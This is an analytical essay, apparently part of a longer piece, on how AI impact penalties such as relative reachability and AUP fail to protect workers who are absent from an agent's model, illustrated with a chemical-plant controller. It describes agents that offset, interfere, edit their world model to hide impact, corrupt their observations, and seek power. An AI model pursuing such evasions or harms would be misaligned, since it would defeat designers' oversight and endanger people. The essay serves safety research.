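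In large worlds, an agent may never be able to reach exactly the same state twice, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for reaching a similar one. If the closest state the agent can reach is a distance δ from the target, the target counts as reachable to the degree e^(−δ). This is sensible for a chair that ends up an inch from where it was, but a hall with a dead worker in it may be very similar, in temperature, pressure and the position of the equipment, to the same hall with a living one. If the distance between them is 0.1, the agent loses only about a tenth of its access to each state in which the worker is alive, and the penalty for the death drops from 0.5 to about 0.05. To prevent this, someone has to choose a distance measure that puts life and death far apart.

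AUP with random goals has nearly the opposite problem. If the agent can stay in any state it reaches and delays do not matter, the value of a random goal depends only on the highest number it assigns to any state still within reach. With K states within reach and random numbers between 0 and 1, that highest number averages K / (K + 1), which barely changes when K falls from 1,024 to 512. The table shows the results for a world with ten yes-or-no features. The AUP penalty is divided by its scale, and both columns leave out λ.

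| Permanent loss | Added RR penalty | AUP penalty with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 5th | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 10th | 0.001 | 0.25 |

AUP barely penalizes the first death because hundreds of other states remain, and one of them is nearly as good for almost any random goal. Drawing more goals would not help, since it only brings the penalty closer to this average. The same calculation helps explain AUP's success in Damage. In a world of 40 states, half of which include the person, the penalty for the first death is about 2.4 percent of the scale, twice the 1.2 percent needed to justify a two-step detour. With 1,024 states, it is 0.1 percent, and the same agent would run the person over to save two steps. This rough estimate assumes a static world and does not carry over to SafeLife, where the auxiliary reward had a structure that the network had learned.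 But it suggests that random goals protected the human in Damage partly because the world was so small.

### What a large enough reward can buy

RR is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so the amount it subtracts in any one step can never exceed λ. AUP in its original form has the same limit for an action that only lowers the value of the auxiliary goals, because such an action cannot remove more value than the total by which the penalty is divided. The task reward has no limit, so whatever λ the designers choose, a plan that gains more than λ outweighs the largest penalty that a single action of this kind can bring.

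The chemical plant made 100 points an hour with the scrubber off and 98 with it on. Suppose the model represents one worker as alive or dead, and the controller can clean the air again later. Suppose also that the controller uses undiscounted RR with the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each change once. The penalty for killing the worker is then half of λ. If λ is 100, the penalty is 50 points, and the extra 2 points an hour offset it in 25 hours.

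λ has to be much larger for a controller that plans over a long period. With a discount factor of 0.996 per hour, an extra 2 points an hour forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.996), or 500 points, so λ has to exceed 1,000 before the penalty protects the worker. Even then, the total penalty for the deaths of the whole shift, spread over any number of steps, would be less than λ. A plan worth λ more points would therefore outweigh the penalty for the deaths of everyone in the hall, however many there were.

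Raising λ further does not solve this, because the penalty counts a worker and a rubber seal equally. If λ is 1,000, the first seal that wears out permanently also brings a 500-point penalty, and the controller's best plan may be to make nothing.

None of this is a defect by the standards of the penalties' designers. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent that would still break eggs to make an omelette. Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. Lindner and colleagues mention another interpretation, from optimization theory, in which each value of λ corresponds to a hard limit on impact, and the best plan under the penalty is the best plan within that limit. To choose the λ that corresponds to "no deaths", a designer would need to know how much the agent could gain by killing someone, and so would already know about the dangerous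 plan.

### Where the weights would come from

Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often value access to some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum. Combined with a well-chosen λ, these weights could make the penalty for a death far larger than the penalty for a broken vase.

In principle, weighting the states can make the penalty for a death much larger than the penalty for a broken vase. Consider a model with one person and one vase, and hence four states. The designer has to put most of the weight on the state in which the person is alive and the vase is already broken, because that state stays within reach after the vase breaks but not after the person dies. If that state has a weight of 0.9 and the other three share the remaining 0.1 equally, the penalty is about 0.93 for the death and 0.07 for the vase. The more obvious choice,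 splitting nearly all the weight evenly between the two states in which the person is alive, gives a penalty of almost 1 for the death but still 0.5 for the vase, because half of the weight is on states in which the vase is whole.

Weights can also keep the penalty for each death from shrinking as more people die. For ten workers, the designer could choose the ten states in which exactly one of them is alive and give each a weight of 0.1. Each death then makes one of those states unreachable and adds 0.1 to the penalty. AUP can achieve something similar more naturally, with a separate living-person goal for each worker.

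In both cases, the designer has to know which features of the model stand for living people and how many there are. Workers who receive such weights are no longer unlabeled. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback, so the designer doesn't have to write them down. But people then have to judge outcomes that differ in whether someone has died, and be able to recognize that difference in what the system shows them. Turner and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with another approach, which infers what matters from the state of the world when the agent arrives. If a room is full of unbroken vases, people must have taken care not to break them. This avoids asking anyone, but it relies on assumptions about how people behave and what they can control.

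Tuning λ requires less, because the agent needs no information about people. The testers can keep that information to themselves and give the agent a single number. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld, and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. The agent could not observe that score, which reflected what the designers wanted, including safe behavior. Tuning a plant controller this way would require trials in which people can be harmed and someone counts the casualties.

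A single penalty weight, λ, also cannot distinguish a person from a vase, and a weight tuned in tests suits only the rewards in those tests. In the gridworlds where Krakovna and colleagues tuned their penalties, completing the task earned 50 points. A λ of 200 would put the penalty for the first death at 100 points, which is enough to deter an agent from killing for 50. If the same agent later gets a task worth 5,000 points and the quickest way to complete it kills someone, the penalty is still 100 points and may not deter it.

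## What do the penalties register when people are missing from the model?

The agents in the experiments could all observe the things their designers wanted them to spare, but the controller in the first version of the chemical plant could not observe workers, because nothing in its model corresponded to one. A designer who knows about an unlabeled person can raise λ or add an auxiliary goal so that the penalty for that person's death is large enough. Neither adjustment penalizes the death of an unmodeled person, as a short proof shows.

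### Two situations, one model state

Let m(S) be the state that the model assigns to a real situation S. Suppose the model records only whether the air is clean or foul. The air is clean in both situations A and D, but ten people who are alive in A are dead in D. The model assigns both to the state "clean air", so m(A) = m(D).

Krakovna and colleagues write RR and AUP as two cases of one formula, which they call a *value-difference measure*:

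penalty = sum over x of weight(x) × g(V_x(baseline state) − V_x(actual state))

For RR, x ranges over the states in the model, and V_x is how easily the agent can reach x. For AUP, x ranges over the auxiliary rewards, and V_x is how much of x the agent could still collect. The function g determines whether gains count as well as losses.

Every V_x takes a model state as its input, and m(A) = m(D), so each V_x has the same value in both situations. The baseline state also comes from the model, so it cannot reintroduce the difference. Each term of the sum is therefore the same for A and D, and so is the total.

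Turner and colleagues treat the value of each auxiliary goal as a coordinate, so each state is a point in a space with one dimension per goal. The penalty is the distance between two points, which is zero for A and D because they are the same point.

The proof does not depend on the weights, the number of goals or the form of g. Designers could draw any number of auxiliary rewards, weight the states in any way and set λ as high as they liked, and A and D would still get equal penalties. If two plans differ in nothing else that the model records, the optimizer chooses between them by task reward alone, so it picks the plan that ends in D if that plan saves a little power.

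The result shows only that the penalties for A and D are equal, not that they are zero. It also assumes that the two situations continue to look the same to the system. Many systems treat their whole record of past readings as the state, so if the deaths later change a reading, the two records will differ, and the penalties may too.

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of earlier proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that any agent in the real world has to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it with its own imperfect model. They worry that as an agent learns more, its measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by the word. They compare this to a believer who loses their faith and no longer regards private blasphemy as a serious act. They also worry that an agent that can edit its own model has an incentive to edit it so that its plans appear to have little impact.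 Merging "worker alive" and "worker dead" into one state would do that, so a system that starts with people in its model may not keep them there.

In March 2023, Naiff and Goel found little work on either worry. They proposed testing the penalties in toy worlds where the agent has only partial observations and an imperfect model. In the original experiments, neither Turner and colleagues nor Krakovna and colleagues removed a human from the state, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

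Deleting the human from Damage would reveal little. The human's square would look empty, so entering it would incur the same penalty as an ordinary step, and the agent would presumably walk straight through. A more informative test would give the hidden human something they need that the agent can observe, such as a heater or a supply of clean water, and count how often the penalty for disturbing it keeps the human alive.

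### Protection by proxy

The penalty can still protect an unmodeled person if whatever would kill them also removes options that the model contains. Naiff and Goel use the moon as an example of such a proxy. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but they would regard its disappearance as an enormous impact because so much else would follow from it. Their condition is that a large change in the proxy should imply a large change in something people care about.

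Naiff and Goel's condition keeps a penalty from applying to trivial changes. Protecting people requires the converse, that every change that kills people also changes the proxy. A penalty on moving the moon meets their condition very well but would protect hardly anyone, because almost nothing that kills people moves the moon.

The small plant example from earlier shows how far the air can serve as a proxy for the person who breathes it. Without the person, the model has two states instead of three, "clean air" and "foul air". The actions and the discount factor of 0.9 stay the same.

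After venting, clean air is one step away, so its reachability has fallen from 1 to 0.9. RR does not count foul air becoming easier to reach, so the penalty, which is the average loss over the two states, is 0.05. Without discounting, the penalty is 0 because the controller can eventually get back to clean air. With the person in the model, the same act had an RR penalty of 0.33.

If the designers keep the clean-air and foul-air goals, the AUP ratio is 1.8 / 18.1, or about 0.10, the same as when the model included the person but no goal depended on them.

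Now suppose the plant has no filter. Clean air becomes unreachable after venting, and RR rises to 0.5 with or without discounting. The clean-air goal loses 9 instead of 0.9, so the AUP ratio rises to 9.9 / 18.1, or about 0.55. The person dies whether or not the plant has a filter. The table also includes a harmless fog that behaves exactly like the poison in the model.

| What the controller vents | Can it clear the air? | The person | RR, undiscounted | RR, discounted | AUP ratio |
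|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Yes | Dies | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmless fog | Yes | Lives | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Poison | No | Dies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Harmless fog | No | Lives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The penalty depends on how permanent the change to the person's habitat is, regardless of how lethal it is. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, AUP subtracts 0.07 for venting a poison that the filter can remove and 0.37 for venting one that stays. If venting earns 0.1 more task reward than doing nothing, the controller vents the removable poison but not the permanent one. It also doesn't vent a harmless fog if the fog is permanent.

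Between these extremes, the outcome turns on how long cleaning takes. If the filter has to run for k steps, the AUP ratio is

(9 × (1 − 0.9^k) + 0.9) / 18.1

With the same λ and the same gain of 0.1, the penalty deters the controller once k reaches 3. A more far-sighted controller accepts much longer poisonings, because a delay of a few steps is a smaller share of the future it plans for. With a discount factor of 0.996, the controller vents as long as the filter can clear the air within 87 steps. If each step lasts a minute, the air may stay poisonous for almost an hour and a half, and people can suffocate in a few minutes.

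Both penalties also measure what the controller could undo, whether or not it ever does. Having a working filter lowers the AUP ratio from 0.55 to 0.10. But a controller with no use for clean air can leave the filter off permanently, and the hall then stays deadly even though the penalty counts the change as a short interruption.

By the same arithmetic, the proxy is likely to protect people less well as the agent becomes more capable. A change counts as permanent only if the agent cannot undo it, so an agent that invents a better filter lowers the penalty for poisoning the hall without helping the people in it. Naiff and Goel make a related point about reachability measures in general. A powerful enough agent has so many actions available that it can have a large impact and still be able to reach its goals.

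### Four ways to make a place unlivable

A large industrial system could make a region uninhabitable in very different ways, and the formulas suggest that the penalties would be far smaller for some of these than for others. The table assumes a model with no people in it. Its entries for RR and AUP are deductions from the formulas, not experimental results.

| Lethal change | Size of the physical change | Can the agent undo it? | Undiscounted RR | AUP |
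|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of poison that breaks down | Tiny | Yes, by waiting | 0 | Small, possibly 0 |
| A lasting loss of oxygen | Large | No | High if the model records oxygen | High only if enough goals need oxygen |
| Waste heat that fades when the machines stop | Several degrees across a region | Yes, by stopping | 0 | Small |
| Farmland covered by equipment | Vast | Perhaps, by dismantling it | 0 if the fields recover | Probably high, for reasons unrelated to food |

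The trace of poison is the most worrying case. Carbon monoxide can kill at concentrations well below one percent of the air, too little to affect a pump or a conveyor. If the model has no reading for the gas, releasing it doesn't change the state and incurs no penalty. Even with a reading, the penalty is limited if the poison soon breaks down. Turner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a reversible change can alter the value of any auxiliary goal. If each step lasts an hour, the discount factor is 0.996 and the poison breaks down within a day, that limit is about 23 points out of a possible 250.

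Rollouts can remove even that penalty. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared the two simulated futures only at the ninth step, so in a model without people, a poison that was gone by then would leave the futures identical and incur no penalty. If the model included the victims, they would still be dead at the ninth step, and the comparison would register the difference.

RR does best with oxygen. Oxygen makes up about a fifth of the air, and people lose consciousness long before it runs out. If the model distinguishes normal air from depleted air and the agent has no way to restore the oxygen, half of the model's states become unreachable and the RR penalty is 0.5. Any other lasting yes-or-no change gets the same penalty, so making it strong enough to discourage oxygen depletion would also discourage changes the designers want to allow.

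The AUP penalty depends on which goals are in the set. A goal that involves a furnace or a combustion engine loses most of its value when the oxygen is removed, so a set with many such goals would produce a large penalty. Goals about electric machinery might even gain a little value, because electric motors run without oxygen and steel rusts more slowly. With random goals in a world of ten yes-or-no features, the penalty for the first permanent loss was only about 0.001 of the scale, so the agent would give up the oxygen for a trivial improvement in output.

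Waste heat kills people in a way that does not affect most machines. The body cools itself as sweat evaporates, which happens only if the air can take up more moisture. The *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures how far evaporation can cool a surface. As it approaches skin temperature, people can no longer get rid of their own heat, even if they rest in the shade and drink plenty of water. Many electronic components work at temperatures far above skin temperature.

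The heat would fade if the machines stopped, so the undiscounted RR penalty is zero. AUP penalizes the days the region would take to cool, as a share of all the reward its goals could ever yield. But an optimizer has no reason to stop productive machines. The region could stay too hot for people as long as the factory runs, which might be centuries, while the agent keeps the option of switching everything off.

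Covered farmland is the only one of the four changes visible from an airplane. People starve when the harvests fail, months after the agent has put up the last panel or cooling tower, and a model without people does not connect harvests to survival. RR penalizes covering the fields only if the model describes them and the agent cannot restore them. The penalty might be large if the model tracks the soil and the soil doesn't recover.

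AUP has a better claim to protecting people missing from the model. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, first proposed it in a 2018 forum post that contrasted painting a few cars pink with tiling the universe with pink cars. Painting a few cars leaves almost every other goal as achievable as before, while tiling the universe leaves very little else possible. Covering a region with general-purpose machinery is likely to raise the attainable value of many goals, and AUP counts gains as well as losses, so the penalty could be heavy. But the penalty would be the same whether the region fed many people or was a desert that fed nobody.

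The physical size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to its penalty, and penalizing physical size instead would also work poorly. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by Stuart Armstrong about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. RR and AUP avoid this mistake because they measure the agent's options rather than mass, but that measure has no closer connection to what a human body needs.

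### When people leave traces

People who are missing from a model may still affect variables in it. They draw power, open doors, use water and clear jams, and a controller may record all of this without representing the people responsible. Their deaths would then change variables that the penalty covers.

Suppose the plant shares a generator with the workers' quarters. The quarters use 40 percent of the power, and the model records only the spare power. The designers choose one auxiliary goal, which rewards spare power. While the workers live, this goal earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If the controller vents and the workers die, the goal earns 0.6 once and 1 per step from then on, for a total of 9.6. The change is 3.6, which is 60 percent of the scale.

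Under AUP, the workers' deaths register as a gain. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the penalty would be substantial, but a version that penalizes only losses would subtract nothing. Under RR, the deaths would count as a loss, because the state in which something draws 40 percent of the power has become unreachable. In a model with just the two levels of demand, the RR penalty is 0.5.

Both results hold only if the controller has no other way to produce the same readings. If it can disconnect the quarters at any time, an agent that wanted spare power would do so on the next step, so that goal is worth 9.24 even while the workers are alive. Their deaths then raise its value only to 9.6, and the AUP penalty falls from 60 percent of the scale to about 4 percent. RR has a similar weakness. If the controller has an electric heater that can draw as much power as the quarters did, it can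 still reach the old level of demand, so the undiscounted penalty falls from 0.5 to 0 even if the heater is never switched on.

A trace therefore protects people well only if the agent cannot imitate or remove it. Skilled repair work might be such a trace in a plant whose machines break down in ways the controller cannot fix. If the repairs stopped, every goal that needs those machines would lose value. This gives the workers some protection while the plant depends on them, but each step toward full automation reduces it.

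The model must also predict that the trace will disappear, which is harder than recording it. Suppose a feed line jams now and then and a worker clears it within the hour. A controller with no workers in its model would learn that jams clear within an hour, as if this were a property of the feed line. When it simulates venting poison, it predicts that jams will still clear, because nothing in the model connects the gas with the feed line. The penalty for the first poisoning therefore does not count the lost repairs.

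An agent could learn the connection from data, but only if the data included poison followed by jams that went uncleared. Krakovna and colleagues' agents started by assuming that no state could be reached from any other, then built up their estimates of reachability from the transitions they encountered. In a real plant, an agent could learn the connection from experience only after people had died. A simulator could supply the cases if its designers had included workers and worked out what the gas would do to them.

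### Goals that depend on what the agent observes

The difficulty grows when the auxiliary goals concern the agent's observations rather than the state of the world. Turner's first version of AUP used goals of this kind, which scored sequences of actions and observations. The single auxiliary reward in SafeLife was similar.

A discussion on the forum produced an example of what such goals can miss, most likely from Daniel Filan, a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) whose later essay on test cases for impact measures appears in CHAI's *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures* (2019). An agent is playing Go online against a friend. With its first action, it irreversibly replaces the friend with a simple Go program, while the screen continues to display the friend's name. The agent can no longer win a game against its friend, but the goal "win against my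 friend" is scored from the later screens, which still show a game, the friend's name and possibly a victory. The penalty therefore registers no loss in the agent's ability to achieve the goal.

Turner replied that the example was inconsistent, because a goal that didn't depend on who was playing was not really about the friend. Turner argued that the penalty would register the swap if a high score required proof of the opponent's identity. The critic answered that the argument would still hold if the goal included a check of the name on the screen, because the swap makes that name unreliable. Turner then attributed the problem to a separate technical detail of the calculation and expected to correct it.

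The critic seems to have the stronger argument about hidden changes. A goal can require more evidence, but the action that does the harm may also corrupt the evidence. In the later gridworlds, Turner and colleagues defined the auxiliary rewards over states, which solves the problem as long as the state includes the opponent's identity. The problem remains for an agent that has to infer the state from its readings.

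Suppose the designers want to protect the workers at the chemical plant without modeling them, so they add a goal that rewards a steady count of ten badges at the badge reader in the hall. If all ten workers die there wearing their badges, the count stays at ten until someone removes the bodies. Until then, the goal keeps its full value and the penalty registers nothing.

Another reader of Turner's post gave a more extreme example, comparing two actions. The first switches off the agent's observations for an hour. The second also releases a helper that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. A goal about what the agent later observes of those people would have the same value after either action, and so would a goal about how "people" behave. The scenario is far-fetched, but a strong optimizer searches for plans that score well, and a plan that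 doesn't change the agent's measurements avoids the penalties based on them.

These examples complicate an early claim for AUP. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists independence from any particular way of representing the world among the properties that AUP probably has. It criticizes RR for lacking this property, since RR needs both a sensible description of states and a good measure of distance between them. AUP with goals over observations does work without a fixed list of states, but its penalty still misses anything that does not affect the observations, just as the penalty in the two-state plant misses an unmodeled person.

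In the same post, Turner was more cautious about near-term agents, which he wrote would need auxiliary goals directly related to the parts of the environment they should be careful with. For a robot on a factory floor, he suggested goals loosely connected with cleaning and stacking pallets, and he guessed that the robot would then move around fairly carefully. Turner and colleagues later speculated that a few such goals might be enough even when the agent observes only part of the world. They imagined training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and then using those skills as its auxiliary goals. The agent would be penalized for anything that affected its ability to do any of the three.

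A robot with those goals would probably go around a person carrying a vase. It would leave breathable air in the hall only if the vases, the cleaning or the widgets required it, and a widget press can run just as well in pure nitrogen.

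## When does comparison with doing nothing hide a death?

Even if the model records a death, the agent may not be penalized for it. RR and AUP compare what happened with a baseline, so killing someone who would also be dead in the baseline adds little or no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds that show how a badly chosen baseline distorts an agent's behavior. Nobody dies in either gridworld, but the same calculation applies to people.

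### Sushi and a vase

In the first gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt.

The agents kept a table of learned values and trained for 10,000 episodes, taking fewer random actions over time. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 stands for the desired behavior and 0 for the unsafe behavior. They also tuned the penalty weights, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain a score of 0.

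An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the sushi alone. With the starting state baseline, RR and AUP agents scored 0. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state that contains it, so these agents took the sushi away to keep the world as it was. With the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the comparison state too, so the agents left it alone.

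Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*. Turner and colleagues found it in a test where an AUP agent with the starting state baseline blocked a pallet headed to a person. Interference can save lives, since an agent that resists all change has a reason to close someone else's leaking valve. But it has the same reason to lock the doors when the workers try to go home. In a note added to her AXRP interview, Krakovna warned that such an agent might seek control of its environment to stop people from eliminating options.

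In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, five of eight versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A sixth version did so some of the time. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty until the agent destroys it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The two versions that avoided it ignored gains and penalized only irreversible changes, so they did not penalize taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible.

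All eight versions passed this test with the stepwise baseline. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue at most once, and every later comparison starts with the vase intact.

When a person takes the place of the vase, offsetting means killing the person. Suppose the controller in the small plant earns a one-time reward for closing the leaking valve. The inaction baseline then compares every later step with a state in which the person is dead. The values of the clean-air, foul-air and living-person goals differ from the baseline by 1, 1 and 10. The controller can bring all three differences to zero by venting gas, which kills the person, and most of its incentive to do so comes from the goal that the designers added to protect that person. Discounted RR gives it a much weaker incentive, about 0.06 per step. Undiscounted RR gives it no incentive to kill, but doesn't penalize the killing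 either.

The table shows when undiscounted RR counts the death of a worker whom the model represents as alive or dead. The last column assumes rollouts.

| How the worker dies | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller gasses a safe hall | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Someone else's leak fills the hall while the controller does nothing | Counts | Free | Free |
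| The controller closes that leak, then gasses the hall later | Counts | Free | Counts |
| The controller starts a reactor that kills if left alone, then gasses the hall | Counts | Counts | Mostly counts at startup, before anyone dies |
| The controller opens a slow leak and never closes it | Counts | Counts | Counts only at the opening |

### People who would die anyway

Krakovna and colleagues themselves pointed out a weakness of the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee inside spills. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. By the same reasoning, it would get no penalty for injuring a passenger whom the crash would have injured just as badly.

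The inaction baseline avoids this if the trip starts in a garage, because the comparison is then with a parked car. The forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this baseline does not depend on what the agent has done. Krakovna and colleagues suggested instead replacing the no-op with a default such as "follow the road", but added that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

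Some chemical reactions are like the winding road. Suppose a reactor needs a cooling command every minute, and without it the reactor overheats and fills the hall with deadly gas ten minutes later. The rollouts use a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. When the controller starts the reactor, a worker dies in the simulated future where it does nothing more, so it receives 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the full penalty for a death before anyone is hurt. Once the reactor is running, the worker dies in the baseline anyway. If the controller now gasses the hall, it is penalized only for the ten minutes of life the worker loses relative to that baseline, which is the remaining 10 percent.

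A single penalty weight has to be low enough to let the controller start the reactor and high enough to deter it from killing. Such a weight exists only if running the plant is worth more than about nine times what the controller would gain by killing. The plant in the first example made 98 points an hour safely and 2 more by poisoning the hall, a ratio of 49, so a suitable weight exists. If the uncooled reactor killed within one minute, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and no weight would work for this plant.

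AUP adds a further problem because it penalizes gains as well as losses. In the small three-state plant, suppose that doing nothing fouls the hall in the next step. Gassing the hall then leads to the same state as doing nothing, so the penalty is exactly zero for any set of goals. Cooling the reactor keeps the person alive, and AUP penalizes this as a rescue, with the same ratio of 0.57 as closing the leaking valve. With a λ of 0.67, the controller loses about 0.38 points at every step in which it keeps the person alive.

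The designers could define doing nothing as an orderly shutdown that leaves the hall safe. Krakovna's remark on AXRP that "doing nothing" is poorly defined in the real world matters here because the definition determines who is already dead in the baseline. But to choose a safe shutdown procedure, an engineer has to know what would hurt the workers. The baseline then depends on the engineer's model of people, even though the agent still doesn't need one.

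### Leaving a leak open

Another weakness concerns harm that the agent has set in motion and could still stop. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because one step later the broken vase is already the default outcome. So the agent goes straight to the store, and the vase breaks.

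In the plant, suppose the controller opens a bypass valve that will fill the hall with gas unless the controller closes it in the next step. Once the controller has been penalized for opening the valve, it is in the same position as a controller that found someone else's leak, because the formula doesn't depend on who caused the leak. AUP would penalize it for closing the valve but not for leaving the valve open.

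Krakovna said on AXRP that she had once considered the stepwise baseline clearly better, but that examples like the door had changed her mind. Closing the door is also offsetting, and it is desirable, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, good or bad. She discussed this on the LessWrong forum, where she posts as Vika, in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020).

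The future-tasks paper recommends returning to the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent in the conveyor belt example earned points for every step the vase was whole, it would lose points by breaking the vase after rescuing it.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that designers could do this for ambitious tasks. If an AI system develops a cure for cancer, the purpose is everything the cured patients go on to do, and nobody can list all of that in a reward. The omission is dangerous with an inaction baseline because the patients die in that baseline, so a penalty on all changes would grow with every patient who survived. Krakovna had no good answer. She considered resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task or part of one, but called the idea hacky. She also worried that the inaction baseline becomes less relevant the longer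 an agent runs, since it describes a world where the agent never acted.

### Harm that arrives late

Inaction rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm when it sets the harm in motion, but the later the harm comes, the smaller the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight of a permanent loss halves about every 69 steps of delay. After 500 steps, about 0.7 percent of the weight is left, so if the penalty for an immediate death is 50 points, the penalty for the same death 500 steps later is about a third of a point. If each step lasts one minute, that smaller penalty would apply to releasing a gas that takes a little over eight hours to reach a lethal level.

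Some industrial poisons cause disease decades after exposure. If each step lasts an hour and the discount factor is 0.9999, a death twenty years away keeps about one forty-millionth of its weight. To keep half of that weight, the designers would need a discount factor of about 0.999996.

The agent discounts its task reward as well as the penalty, so a reward that arrives at the same time as the death shrinks by a similar factor. The danger is in plans that earn reward now and cause a death much later, such as skipping the treatment of waste that will reach a well in ten years.

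The nine-step rollouts in the AUP experiments would add no penalty for a harm that begins at step 500. Turner and colleagues reported that the length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events, which is easy when an episode lasts 20 steps. Designers who know about a slow poison can simulate far enough ahead to include its effects, but they can't tell how far to simulate for a hazard they have not thought of.

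Rollouts also depend on the model that generates them. If the model has no state in which a person is dead, even a century-long rollout will not show a death. In the future-tasks experiments, the agents learned the effects of doing nothing from their own experience, and assumed that a state would stay the same if they had not yet tried doing nothing in it. Krakovna and colleagues found that this worked about as well as an exact model in their gridworlds. But a plant controller that learned this way, and had never waited after releasing a slow poison, would predict that the hall would stay as it was.

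### An exact definition of interference

The future-tasks paper also tries to derive a penalty from the reason side effects matter. People may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, and side effects can make that harder. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. The task is to reach a state drawn at random from all those the agent might have to reach. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that requires the vase to be intact.

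On its own, this reward brings back interference, and in the sushi world the agent took the food in every episode. The remedy is an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline since the start. Both agents set out for the same goal, and the real one collects its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs N steps and the imaginary one needs M, a future task in a deterministic world is worth

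γ^max(N, M)

If the imaginary agent can never reach a task's goal, the real agent gets no reward for that task, whatever it does. For example, the person eats the sushi by default, so the agent gains nothing by saving it for later. In deterministic worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

The paper then defines an *interference incentive*, which the extra reward creates if some behavior would earn more than following the baseline when there is no task reward. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds. In the sushi world, agents that used a neural network to approximate the method interfered 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 times without the imaginary agent. The approximation was less reliable at preventing side effects. In the hardest gridworld, these agents still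 got about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for agents with no extra reward.

Under this definition, rescuing someone can count as interference. If a stranger's valve is leaking and the controller has no task, doing nothing must earn at least as much reward as closing the valve, even though the person dies. Krakovna and colleagues accept that defaults can be bad, but hold that such outcomes are not side effects because the agent didn't cause them. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it doesn't protect people in a plant that becomes deadly when its controller stops. If designers install the controller while the reactor is running, the baseline from then on is that the workers die, and the method would not penalize their deaths once they had occurred.

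Filan noted on AXRP that the definition concerns only what an agent should do when it has no task. It doesn't rank ways of carrying out a task, some of which may kill people. Krakovna agreed and had no solution.

When the outcome of doing nothing depends on chance, the right comparison is with what would actually have happened this time. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the accident happen when it would have happened anyway, and leave the vase whole otherwise. Comparing with an average over the possibilities would reduce the penalty for killing people in danger. If a worker has a 90 percent chance of dying by default, undiscounted RR with an averaged baseline would penalize killing them only a tenth as much as usual.

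In a simulator, designers can fix the random seed and replay the same events without the agent's action. Krakovna and colleagues proposed this but did not know how to do it outside a simulation, where nobody can replay the day to see whether the worker would have lived.

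## Would limiting the agent's own power protect people anyway?

A penalty that doesn't register a death might still prevent it by keeping the agent from becoming powerful. Alex Turner, who devised AUP, came to see this as the main reason to want such a penalty. An optimizer that never takes over the land, energy and machinery people depend on might leave them alive even if nothing in its model corresponds to them. The argument rests on three claims:

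- An optimizer that is indifferent to people destroys their surroundings mainly because it is gathering resources.
- Resources make it better able to pursue almost any goal, including AUP's auxiliary goals.
- AUP subtracts more for that increase in ability than the resources would earn on the task.

If all of these hold, designers don't need a proxy such as clean air, because the penalty depends on what the agent can do, not on anyone's habitat.

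### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner defines an impact on someone as a change in their ability to get what they want. A catastrophe destroys that ability, and an "objective" catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, destroys it for many different agents. The agents do not have to be present. In Turner's example, breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there even if the tank is empty. Filling an empty production hall with poison would likewise count as an impact on anyone who might want to work in it.

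In this account, *power* is the ability to achieve goals in general. Turner compares a power-seeking machine to someone who takes over another person's settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. The newcomer has many options, including leaving, while the former owner can do almost nothing with the land. The newcomer may do this without hating the owner, because more resources help with most goals and both people need the same ones.

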